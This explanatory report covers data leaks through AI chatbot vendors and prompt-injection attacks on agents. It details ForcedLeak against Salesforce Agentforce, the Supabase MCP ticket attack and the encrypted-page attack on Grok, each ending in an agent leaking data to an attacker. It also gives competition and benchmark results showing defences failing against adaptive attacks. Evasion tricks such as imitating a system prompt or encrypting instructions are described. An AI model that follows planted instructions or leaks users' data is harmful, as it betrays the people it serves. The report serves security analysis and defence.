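Programmers call this fault an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). According to Communications of the ACM, it lets people reach information by guessing or changing a number or other identifier. In the fictional game, the owner of account 731 could see the purchases of account 732 by changing one digit.

The missing check on the number was a more serious fault than the password. A strong password would have kept Carroll and Curry out of the test account, but they write that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have retrieved the same data. That would include the manager of a single restaurant. If the server had checked which restaurant each application belonged to, the password 123456 would have given access only to a test restaurant with no real applicants.

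Carroll and Curry say they could have retrieved the data of more than 64 million people, which matches the record number. If Paradox numbered its records consecutively from 1, about 64 million existed. However, Paradox says in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of them were chat interactions with no candidate attached and no candidate's personal data. If so, fewer than about 32 million records contained personal data, but Paradox has not published the number. Some people may also have applied more than once, so the number of people could be lower still.

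Five of the seven records the researchers downloaded contained candidates' personal data. That is a higher share than Paradox's description suggests, but seven records are too few to show that the description is wrong. Even if only half of all records contained personal data, a random sample of seven would include at least five such records 23% of the time.

Paradox is confident that only the two researchers had used the test account, which had been idle since 2019 and which it admits it should have closed. That does not rule out that someone with an ordinary restaurant account had changed a number in the same way. Paradox does not mention searching for such requests in its statement, though it says that only the researchers viewed candidates' information.

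Carroll and Curry couldn't find a public address for reporting the fault, so they emailed people at random. They reported the problem at 5:46 p.m. on 30 June. The password had stopped working by 7:31 p.m., and Paradox confirmed the next evening that the repair was complete. The company also promised to publish a security contact and start a programme that pays outsiders for reporting faults.

Paradox described the weak password as an isolated oversight, but Krebs on Security (2025) found other poor passwords at the company. In June 2025, malware stole hundreds of them from a Paradox developer's device. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for Paradox accounts connected with several large clients, including Lockheed Martin and Pepsi. Seven digits allow only 10 million combinations, which software can try almost instantly when it doesn't have to go through a login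 page.

Paradox replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required a second proof of identity since 2020. But the thieves also stole the developer's password for the company's central login system and a cookie from a successful login, set to expire in December 2025. The system may have stopped accepting the cookie before then, and Krebs on Security does not report that anyone used the stolen credentials against a client.

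### How thieves used Drift's tokens

Criminals did take customer data through another chatbot vendor that August. Drift, a product of the sales-software company Salesloft, is a chat agent that businesses put on their websites, mainly to talk to potential buyers. Many of these businesses connected it to Salesforce, an online service where companies keep customer records and often support tickets.

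The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets a company give one program access to another without handing over a password. An administrator approves the connection once, and the program receives a token that it presents with each request. Drift kept its customers' tokens in computing space it rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Like the Discord token, each one could be used by anyone who held it, so a thief needed no password or second factor to request anything from Salesforce that the customer had allowed Drift to see.

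Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to find out how the thieves got the tokens. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. Salesloft has not explained how the intruder entered the GitHub account. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), which speculates where the public record is incomplete, suggests that the stored code contained AWS keys. This is plausible because Mandiant found that the intruder had searched for secrets and copied some from the software's settings.

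The thieves used the tokens from 8 to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) for Google's threat intelligence group. They counted the records in each company's Salesforce, exported large volumes of them and searched the exported data for passwords and keys. They also used tokens from a related product, Drift Email, to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's own software. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

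Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The thieves did not succeed at all of them, though the figure is sometimes repeated as the number of companies breached. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* includes the identity company Okta among the 700, and Okta lost no data. By then nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that the campaign had involved them, and more than 20 of those were security vendors. Others may have lost data without announcing it.

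Okta had configured Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that Salesforce therefore rejected the valid token when the thieves used it from another address. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that many companies don't set up such restrictions because the work is slow and needs help from every vendor.

The security company Zscaler had no such restriction. It had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but left the token active until the end of August to make sure that nothing still depended on it. The thieves used the token during that time. SpyCloud also lost data, although it was no longer a Salesloft customer. Trend Micro infers that nobody had deactivated SpyCloud's token when the contract ended.

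### Passwords in support tickets

Cloudflare (2025), which carries and protects traffic for many websites, published a detailed timeline of what the thief did with its token. Cloudflare had used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. On 12 August the thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system and listed the kinds of records there. Over the following days the thief counted the customer accounts, studied how support staff handled cases and looked up Salesforce's limits on how much data a program could request.

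On 17 August the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in a little over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare did not start investigating until Salesforce and Salesloft warned it on 23 August. It then reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

The stolen text included customers' contact details, their correspondence with support and internal comments by Cloudflare's staff. Drift's token gave access to all the support cases, so even customers who had never opened the chat window could have their data stolen.

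Cloudflare does not ask customers to put credentials in support tickets, but customers sometimes paste in keys or logs when asking for help. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which let a program manage a customer's Cloudflare services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. It could not replace credentials for other companies' systems, so it told customers to replace any they had ever shared in a ticket.

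These credentials were probably worth more to the thieves than the tickets. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the campaign mainly aimed to harvest them, and saw the thieves looking for AWS keys and for tokens to Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse large databases. A customer list is useful for fraud and further attacks, but a working AWS key can give thieves access to a company's own servers, which have no connection to Drift. SpecterOps observes that Salesforce had in effect become a place to exchange credentials, because so many companies kept them in case notes.

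Cloudflare's logs contain a possible example of this spread. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce, the thief tried to use an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but the token was no longer valid. Cloudflare does not know where the thief got it, but suggests it could have come from another company that used Drift.

### Chattr's database and 302.ai's stored files

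Chattr, another vendor of hiring chatbots for fast-food restaurants, left its database open to anyone who knew how to create an account. *How I pwned half of America's fast food chains, simultaneously* describes how MrBruh, a pseudonymous researcher, found the fault in January 2024. MrBruh had written a program that searched websites ending in ".ai" for settings from Firebase, a Google service for building apps.

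Firebase lets a web page connect directly to a database. On most websites, a server sits between the two and checks each request. Without that server, the database itself has to handle authentication and authorisation, as Evans explains in an excerpt published by the security training organisation SANS. If a developer gets the database's rules wrong, there is no second check.

MrBruh could not read Chattr's database at first. The public could not register on Chattr's website, but Firebase's registration function was still switched on, and anyone who created an account through it could read and change the whole database. Chattr's rules apparently gave every logged-in user full access. The database contained contact details, messages and work shifts for job applicants, restaurant managers and Chattr staff, along with some readable passwords.

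The researchers also reached an administrators' dashboard where they could seemingly accept or reject job applicants, according to 404 Media, which received a 30-minute video of the access. Chattr fixed the flaw the day after MrBruh reported it. The title's "half of America's fast food chains" overstates at least whose data was there. KFC, one of the brands on MrBruh's list, told 404 Media that Chattr worked with only one of its franchisees.

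The exposure at 302.ai needed even less skill. The company resells access to language models from several developers, and in October 2026 Cybernews reported that anyone could open one of its storage areas on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) and Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) both give the total as 17.6 million files. Fadilpašić's headline, *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (2026), gives a slightly higher number.

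Images, video and audio took up almost all of the storage space. A little over 144,000 of the files, or about 0.8%, were chat logs, and more than 26,000 compressed archives also held conversation data. Some logs contained dates of birth and home addresses that users had probably typed in themselves. Others came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer that Cybernews did not name.

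Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything, and the files went offline after it contacted 302.ai. But customers who asked the manufacturer about a purchase may never have heard of 302.ai, and they had no practical way to find out how it stored their conversations.

### The vendor's access as a risk

Better resistance to prompt injection would have prevented none of these exposures. McHire is the closest to a direct test of this, because Carroll and Curry tried to manipulate its chatbot, Olivia. They failed, probably because Olivia could say almost nothing that its programmers had not written, but they reached the applicants' records anyway. The thieves who had Drift's tokens sent their requests directly to Salesforce. People could access Chattr's database and 302.ai's files without sending a message to a model.

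An operator that tests only its chatbot's answers would therefore miss the access its vendor holds. Drift's tokens worked when nobody was chatting, and Zscaler's still worked after the company had stopped using the product. SpecterOps argues that companies that connected Drift had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, mostly without realising it. The security of their Salesforce records then depended partly on how well Salesloft protected its source code.

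A vendor also holds access to many customers' systems in one place. To steal from 700 companies by prompt injection, an attacker would have to find working messages for hundreds of chatbots with different instructions and tools. One intrusion at Salesloft yielded tokens for all affected customers, and Okta's security chief suspected that the thieves had used a script to try the tokens one after another.

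Asking vendors about security before signing a contract gave customers little protection in these cases. Zscaler's security chief told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed its security questionnaire. Paradox announced in February 2019 that it had completed audits for two widely used security standards, and the test account with the password 123456 dates from the same year. Paradox told Krebs on Security that it did not hold its contractors to its internal standards at the time.

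### What the chatbots added

These faults are much older than chatbots built on language models, and they keep appearing in software that has none. In October 2025, thieves broke into Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships, and used its stored tokens to enter its customers' Salesforce accounts. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) puts the number of organisations affected at more than 200. After their discovery at Chattr, MrBruh and two colleagues looked for the same mistake across the web. According to SC Magazine, they found more than 900 websites with badly configured Firebase databases. These exposed 125 million user records (SecurityWeek, *Misconfigured Firebase Instances Expose 125 Million User Records*). MrBruh's first search had covered only ".ai" addresses, so finding Chattr could not show that AI companies were more careless than others.

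McHire's chatbot added little to the damage. An ordinary application form would have collected the same names and phone numbers, and a server that returned any record by number would have exposed them the same way.

Chatbots often place another company between customers and the business they are dealing with. Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* (2024) makes this point about WotNot, whose clients use its service to build their own chatbots. Researchers found identity documents, CVs and medical records in a WotNot storage area that was open to the internet. The chain of companies can also be longer. Ofonagoro's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (November 2026) reported that an incident at Fireworks AI exposed some chats from the AI features of Notion, a note-taking and document service.

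People also tell chatbots things that no form would ask for. 404 Media reports that one researcher gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of an app called Chat & Ask AI, again through a Firebase mistake. But support desks collected free text long before they had chatbots. The passwords in Cloudflare's tickets could have been there without Drift, but the chatbot gave attackers a new way to reach them.

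Haste may have contributed to these leaks. MrBruh expected to find faults because AI companies were rushing out new products, and Malwarebytes argues in *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) that such companies treat security as secondary. This is plausible, but neither source compares how often chatbot vendors leak data with how often other software companies do.

The strongest argument for blaming the chatbot is that companies give it more access to make it useful. A contact form only needs permission to create records in Salesforce. A chatbot that recognises returning customers and directs them to the right salesperson also has to read existing records, though it is hard to see why Cloudflare's chatbot needed the full text of old support cases. If its token had expired quickly or could only create new cases, the thief could not have spent five days studying Cloudflare's records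 before copying them.

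## Salesforce Agentforce and Supabase: instructions hidden in customer messages

The thieves who held Drift's tokens could query Salesforce directly. On 28 July 2025, eleven days before those thefts began, the security firm Noma told Salesforce that an attacker could extract customer records without a token, password or account. The attacker only had to fill in a contact form and wait for an employee to ask an AI agent about the submission. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and made it public on 25 September.

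### ForcedLeak, step by step

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies also use Web-to-Lead, a public web form that stores each enquiry in Salesforce as a sales lead, or record of a possible customer. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes how researchers at Noma used the two together. They first asked the agent a general-knowledge question unrelated to Salesforce. The agent answered, which suggested that it might also carry out unrelated requests planted in a record.

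They put their instructions in the form's Description field because it accepted long text. They then worked out how an employee would normally ask the agent to process a new lead. When someone made that request, the agent read the description and followed both the employee's instructions and the planted ones. According to Willison's *ForcedLeak*, the planted instructions were to provide the email addresses of the company's leads and include an image at the end of the reply.

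The data left in a request for an image. When a browser loads an image, it sends the server the image's full web address, which can include extra text after a question mark. The planted instructions made the agent put the leads' email addresses into the image's address. When the employee's browser requested the image, the attacker's server could log the request and read the data from it. This worked without the employee clicking anything, even if the image didn't exist.

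Salesforce had a defence against this, a Content Security Policy of the kind that Cybernews recommended to Lenovo. The policy allowed images only from listed domains, but one of these, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired. The Hacker News reports that anyone could buy it for as little as $5. The policy didn't check who owned a domain, so it would still have allowed images from this one after a sale.

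Each step of the attack relied on a different permission:

| Step | Permission that allowed it |
|---|---|
| A stranger submits the form | Anyone on the internet may add a lead to the company's Salesforce system |
| An employee asks the agent about the lead | The agent may read text written by strangers |
| The agent looks up other leads | The agent may query records beyond the one in question |
| The agent adds an image to its reply | The agent may write HTML that the employee's browser displays |
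| The browser requests the image | The page may load images from any domain on Salesforce's list |

The first two permissions are hard to remove, because a sales form has to accept messages from strangers and an agent that couldn't read leads would be little use to sales staff. The third was broader than the task required, but the employee could probably have looked up the other leads without the agent, so checking the employee's own permissions might not have blocked the query. The permission to load images from the expired domain served no purpose, so Salesforce could have removed it.

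### Salesforce's repair

Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July and later regained control of the domain. From 8 September, it blocked Agentforce and its Einstein AI services from sending output to any URL not on a trusted list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators had to add every external domain their agents needed or risk disrupting their service.

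In an alert quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce described the list as a way to keep data from leaking "after a successful prompt injection", so the company was planning for some attacks to get past the model. It did not promise that agents would ignore instructions planted in a lead, and a spokesperson told Martin that prompt injection remained "a complex and evolving area".

An outdated list caused the problem, so a list is a good repair only if somebody maintains it. A newer Salesforce product, Agentforce Coworker, has a stricter default: it removes web addresses from its output unless an administrator has approved them. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses `https://docs.google.com` as its example. Anyone can create documents and forms at that address, so a company that approves it is also trusting strangers' pages.

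Salesforce had already made another change in August 2025, citing prompt injection. According to its *Security Advisories*, agents would need a person's confirmation before actions such as updating a customer's contact details, cancelling an order or resetting a password. An employee who had asked only for a summary could then refuse an unexpected password reset. The change would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the agent only read records and wrote a reply. It also gives little protection when the attacker is the one chatting, as in the Instagram takeovers, if the agent asks the attacker to confirm.

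### The Supabase support ticket

An attacker doesn't always need an outside server to receive stolen data. In mid-2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how private data could come back through an ordinary support ticket. They used Supabase, a service that hosts databases for app developers, and Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant. Supabase's MCP server connected the two. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting language models to other software.)

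Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out three levels of access in the demonstration:

- The customer's login could only create that customer's own tickets and messages. Row-level security, which limits the rows each user can see, enforced this.
- A human support agent could read and answer tickets but could not open sensitive tables.
- The developer's assistant used a service account called `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security and could run any SQL on any table.

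The attacker, posing as a customer, filed a ticket containing instructions for the assistant. A developer then asked the assistant to show the latest tickets. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the researchers' account of how the assistant could respond by reading a private table of integration tokens (credentials for connecting to other services) and adding its contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker would only have to reopen the ticket to read the tokens.

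Row-level security stopped even the dishonest customer from reading the tokens directly, so Pomerium understates its value in concluding that it protects data from honest users but not from a confused agent with too much access. The rule failed only because the assistant's account was exempt. If the assistant had used the human support agent's role, the database would not have returned the tokens, whatever the ticket said.

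General Analysis set up the support desk with real software for the test, so no company's systems were broken into. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that its author first wanted to dispute the setup because no security team would approve it. Supabase took the scenario seriously anyway, because many people now build apps alone with AI tools and develop directly on production databases, the live ones that hold customers' data.

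### Supabase's response

Supabase denied that its MCP server bypasses row-level security, saying the database still enforces the rules in full. It added that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in the demonstration. Both statements are accurate, but the rules don't protect a developer whose assistant uses an account exempt from them.

The company had already tried guardrails. It wrapped query results in a warning that told the model not to follow commands in the data, tested this on weaker models that are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice was therefore never to connect an AI agent to production data, and to use a development database or anonymised records instead. For companies that run the model themselves, it suggested CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted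 text away from the model that chooses the actions.

Keeping agents away from production data works well for designing tables and testing code, but it doesn't help a developer who has to read a real ticket to find out why a payment failed. It also rules out using an agent to answer customers.

Supabase also recommends that developers approve each tool call by hand. A developer who asked for a list of tickets and then saw a request to read a table of tokens would have good reason to refuse. But people get tired of approving requests, and Supabase warns that part of a request may be off the screen.

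By May 2026, Supabase was using almost the same ticket attack in its documentation to explain the danger. It told developers not to give customers access to the MCP server, because the server acts with the developer's permissions. Narrower permissions were planned, but a developer who registered an app manually still had to grant it write access to everything the server could use.

### The limits of read-only access

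A simpler remedy is Supabase's read-only mode, which runs queries as a database user who cannot change anything and switches off the server's other tools for making changes. In this mode, the assistant in the demonstration could still have read the tokens but could not have added them to the ticket. Willison notes that this removes one part of the "lethal trifecta", the way to send data back to the attacker.

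Read-only mode blocks only the route through the database, however. After the query, the tokens are still in the assistant's prompt. If the assistant can also send email, open web pages or post to a public code repository, the planted instructions can direct it to send the tokens out that way instead. Supabase calls prompt injection the number one concern even in read-only mode.

Developers also have to switch the mode on. Supabase recommends it and includes it in the connection addresses its dashboard generates, but the plain address in its installation guide leaves it out. A developer who uses the plain address gives the assistant write access to every project in the account. Restricting the assistant to one project is sensible but would not have helped here, because the tickets and tokens were in the same database.

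Datadog Security Labs found a flaw in a different MCP server, Anthropic's reference version for PostgreSQL databases, that let users run arbitrary SQL even though the server was meant to be read-only. Anthropic has since archived that version. Supabase's approach is safer in principle because the database itself can refuse a change if the connecting software fails to.

A support agent that answers tickets can't be read-only. In the fictional game, it has to write its replies in the thread that the customer reads. The game could let the agent write there but limit its reading to the records of the customer who opened the ticket. An attacker who planted instructions in a ticket would then get back only their own data.

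### Grok and the encrypted web page

Attackers can also use planted text to steal data from a chatbot that has no access to a company's customer database. In August 2026, Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) demonstrated an attack on Grok, xAI's consumer chatbot. When the user asked Grok to summarise a web page, Grok sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and messages from that conversation to a server controlled by the researchers. Grok did not warn the user or ask for confirmation.

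The page contained encrypted text, the material needed to decrypt it and a request that Grok do so. Grok ran a Python program to decrypt the text, which contained further instructions. These told Grok to build an additional "decryption key" and include it in a web address. The supposed key was a template with blanks for the user's details and messages. Grok filled in the blanks and opened the address with its browsing tool, which sent the data to the attacker in the same way as the image request in ForcedLeak.

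The encryption hid the instructions from filters, which inspect text but don't run programs. Models can read simple codes such as base64 without help, so a filter built on a model might read them too. But a model has to run a program to undo strong encryption, even when the key is on the same page.

Adversa AI also argues that a model gives more weight to the output of its own program than to text from a web page. This is plausible, since Ye and colleagues found in laboratory tests that models often misidentify the source of text. But Adversa AI reports no success rate for Grok and no comparison with the same instructions in plain text or a simpler code. It acknowledges that a weaker encoding might also get past a particular filter. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack worked, but not how much the encryption contributed. Adversa AI sells a product that it says blocks such attacks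 on coding agents.

The researchers reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026, directly and through its programme for outside bug reports. The company acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix. It did not answer follow-ups on 4 and 10 August, and the attack still worked on 19 August. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), citing Ars Technica, also reported that Grok was still leaking data. By early December 2026, there had been no prominent report of a fix or a public reply from xAI. The company may have fixed the flaw without announcing it, so it is unknown whether the attack still works.

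xAI had received similar warnings before. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* showed in 2024 that Grok could leak user data in the iOS app of the social network X, because it loaded images from outside servers. In a passage quoted by Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, the researcher describes answering many questions about the findings over several weeks, only for xAI to close all of the reports as "Informational".

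### Closing the way out

Willison argues that the attacker's means of sending data out is generally the easiest part of such an attack to remove. He insists on removing it completely, because an attacker will find the 1% of attempts that a filter misses. This was fairly easy for Salesforce, since sales staff lose little if an agent's replies cannot load images from unknown servers.

Grok is harder to fix because it is meant to open web pages. Adversa AI recommends that agents ask for confirmation before contacting a new destination and show the complete request instead of a template. In the Grok attack, a template might have shown only that the agent was about to send a decryption key, while the complete address would have shown the user's own messages.

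A chatbot could instead open only addresses that the user had typed or that already appeared on a page, not ones the model had assembled. That would have blocked this attack, but not every leak. An attacker could still create a page with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and instruct the model to open them in an order that spelled out a name. Such a leak would be slow, and limiting the number of pages opened per request would slow it further.

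A filter on web addresses would not stop the Supabase attack, because the data stayed in the company's own systems until the attacker read the ticket. Ticket replies, comments and shared documents can all expose data to outsiders without a suspicious network request. To find the ways data could leak, an operator has to list every place the agent can write and check who can read it.

The Hacker News quotes Itay Ravia of Aim Labs, which had earlier disclosed EchoLeak, a similar flaw in Microsoft's AI assistant. Ravia described ForcedLeak as a variant of EchoLeak and expected more such flaws in popular agents. Grok's flaw partly supports this prediction, although the data leaked through a browsing tool.

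### Why customer authentication does not help

Suppose the owner of account 732 in the fictional game files a ticket about a missing item and hides instructions in it. A support employee logs in with a password and a second factor, opens the ticket and asks the agent to summarise it. The game has correctly identified both people, and both were allowed to do what they did. If the agent then looks up another player's purchases, the game allows it because the request comes from the employee's session, and the employee is allowed to view any account.

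Stricter login rules would not change this, because the attacker never asks to see the records. Requiring an account to file a ticket would show the operator which account was used to plant the text, but an attacker can create a new account or use a stolen one. Web-to-Lead cannot require an account because it is for people who are not yet customers, and the attack on Grok required only a web page.

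Authorisation helps more, but how much depends on whose data could be stolen. In the Supabase demonstration, a narrower database role would have blocked access to the tokens. In ForcedLeak, authorisation would have helped only if the employee was not allowed to see the other leads. It could not have protected Grok's users, because the stolen messages were their own and Grok had to read them to continue the conversation. Grok lacked a check on where it could send them.

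### Whether anyone has stolen data this way

No public source confirms that a criminal stole data by this route in any of the three cases. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* says that attackers "could have" used the flaw, although its title could suggest that they did. Noma had switched on Web-to-Lead for its own test. Supabase wrote in September 2025 that nobody had reported a customer's data leaking through its MCP server. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* notes that the Grok report describes a controlled demonstration, with no active campaign or count of victims.

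The OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* nevertheless says, in text marked as AI-generated, that the harm is "actual and ongoing". It also lists passwords among the stolen data, which Adversa AI does not. The passwords may come from a separate demonstration on Microsoft 365 Copilot that SC Media mentions in the same article as Grok.

Victims could easily miss a real theft. In ForcedLeak, the employee would have seen an answer to an ordinary question, perhaps with a broken image below it. Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for unusual instructions, which makes sense only if earlier misuse was possible. The domain's registration history could also rule out earlier theft, since no attacker could have received data there if nobody else registered it between its expiry and its recovery. A Supabase attacker would have left more evidence, because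 the stolen tokens would appear in a ticket unless somebody deleted the message.

Criminals may also have had little need for the method. That August, thieves used Drift's tokens to get the same kind of records without waiting for an employee to ask the right question.

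## Attack competitions and benchmarks: how often models give way

The demonstrations against Agentforce, Supabase and Grok show that attacks using planted text can work, but not how often they do. To measure that, researchers need thousands of attempts on systems they control. Since 2025 they have collected these attempts through public competitions, automated attackers and standard sets of test questions.

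### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan invited the public to compete for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 language models working as agents. Zou and colleagues (2025) describe the competition's 44 scenarios in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Each scenario had instructions for the agent, simulated tools and a forbidden outcome that participants tried to bring about. Participants could type to the agent or plant instructions in data it would read, and they did not know which model they were attacking. An automated judge scored each submission, and human experts heard appeals.

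In one scenario, which closely resembles a support desk, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. Its lookup tool accepted any patient's number. The system prompt gave the current user's number and told the agent never to look up anyone else. Participants played that user and tried to get another patient's record. Only the instruction protected the other records, as in the fictional game when the operator has left out the authorisation check.

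Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model gave way repeatedly. The researchers also calculated success rates per user session:

| Attacker's aim | Typed by the user | Planted in data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Cause a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All aims | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

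These rates are higher than 3.4%, probably because one session could contain several attempts. For confidential data, planted instructions worked almost four times as often as typed ones, though the scenarios for the two kinds of attack may not have been equally hard.

Many successful messages imitated a new system prompt, the model's own reasoning or a notice that a new session had begun. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models often infer a text's source from its style.

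The researchers then chose 4,700 successful attacks as a benchmark, called Agent Red Teaming (ART), and ran it on 19 models. A single attack succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. For most models, ten attacks were enough to succeed in nearly all scenarios. ART is harsher than the competition because it contains only attacks that had already worked on some model. More capable models were not consistently more resistant.

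### Customer-service agents asked for confidential records

*CRMArena-Pro*, by Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues at Salesforce (2025), measured what happens when a customer simply asks for stored data. The researchers filled two Salesforce test systems with invented data, one with 29,101 records for a company that sells to other businesses and the other with 54,569 records for a company that sells to consumers. Nine models had to answer questions by querying these systems.

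Most questions tested ordinary office work, but 240 for each company asked for information the agent should have kept private. They covered other customers' details, internal performance figures and company knowledge such as unpublished pricing strategies. The agent was supposed to refuse, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether it did.

In single exchanges about the first company, four of the nine models refused none of the 240 requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused five, the most of any model. The standard prompt had no guidelines on confidentiality, so the models broke no rule by answering. Black Lantern Security's tester similarly got 100 rows of customer data with an ordinary request to a chatbot that was free to answer it.

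The test counted refusals, so an agent that tried to help but fetched the wrong record scored the same as one that revealed the right one. The near-zero refusal rate therefore doesn't show how much data the agents leaked. On two ordinary customer-facing tasks in the same comparison, the models completed only 7% to 39% of the work correctly, so many of their answers to the confidential questions were probably wrong too.

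When the researchers added instructions to decline sensitive requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 62.9% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.2% and Llama 4 Maverick 1.7%. Most models refused less often in longer conversations. The added instructions also lowered some models' scores on the customer-facing tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, though GPT-4o-mini's did not change. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but that only helps if the operator remembers to write them.

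### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Many developers have evaluated their defences against indirect injection with AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. In it, an agent carries out a user's task with simulated tools, and some of the tool output contains planted instructions. AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks makes defences easy to compare, but it also allows a defence to score well by stopping those attacks and little else.

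In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to them. In their automated attacks, a program proposed a message, scored how close it came to the goal and used the result to write better ones. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

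Two of the defences change the prompt. "Spotlighting" marks which text the model should trust, and "prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the success rate was 2% for the fixed attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

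Detectors, which inspect text for signs of an attack, did little better. Three of the four tested let more than 90% of adaptive attacks through, and the fourth let through 71%. One successful message presented the harmful action as a routine step required by company policy. A detector strict enough to catch such messages would also block many legitimate ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

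The researchers gave their attackers favourable conditions, including large computing budgets. The automated attack on the detectors also received each detector's confidence score, which a stranger in a support chat would not normally see. But keeping a defence's workings secret gave little protection in the one case they tested. The attack on a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how MELON worked and 95% of the time with it.

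Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, all of which depend on a model resisting or recognising an attack. They did not test any design that limits what an agent's tools can do, so their results are not evidence against an authorisation check.

### Results for newer models

Gray Swan held another competition in late 2025, this time only for indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, a planted instruction usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not directly comparable with those from the spring, because the scenarios differed and participants also had to hide the attack.

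OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, a model that learned to write prompt injections by competing against models that were learning to resist them. In a copy of Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. Less than a year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that humans collectively succeeded every time on a selection of their tests, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Rates from human competitions may therefore understate what a well-equipped attacker can now do, although OpenAI has not released GPT-Red.

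OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its newer models, then tested them with the same kind of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) those for its successor, and Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, those for another model in the GPT-6 family. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

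| Model | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |

Indirect attacks, which use planted text, worked almost 14 times as often on GPT-6 Sol as on GPT-6 Astra. A customer who learns only that a company's chatbot runs on "GPT-6" therefore knows little about how well it resists these attacks.

These scores partly reflect how well each model learned to resist the kind of attacker used to train it. Gray Swan's test of GPT-6 Astra is a useful check because it used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions. Averaged over the scenarios, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. That is a drop of about two-thirds, compared with 94% in OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks. The two tests measure success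 differently, but both show a real improvement.

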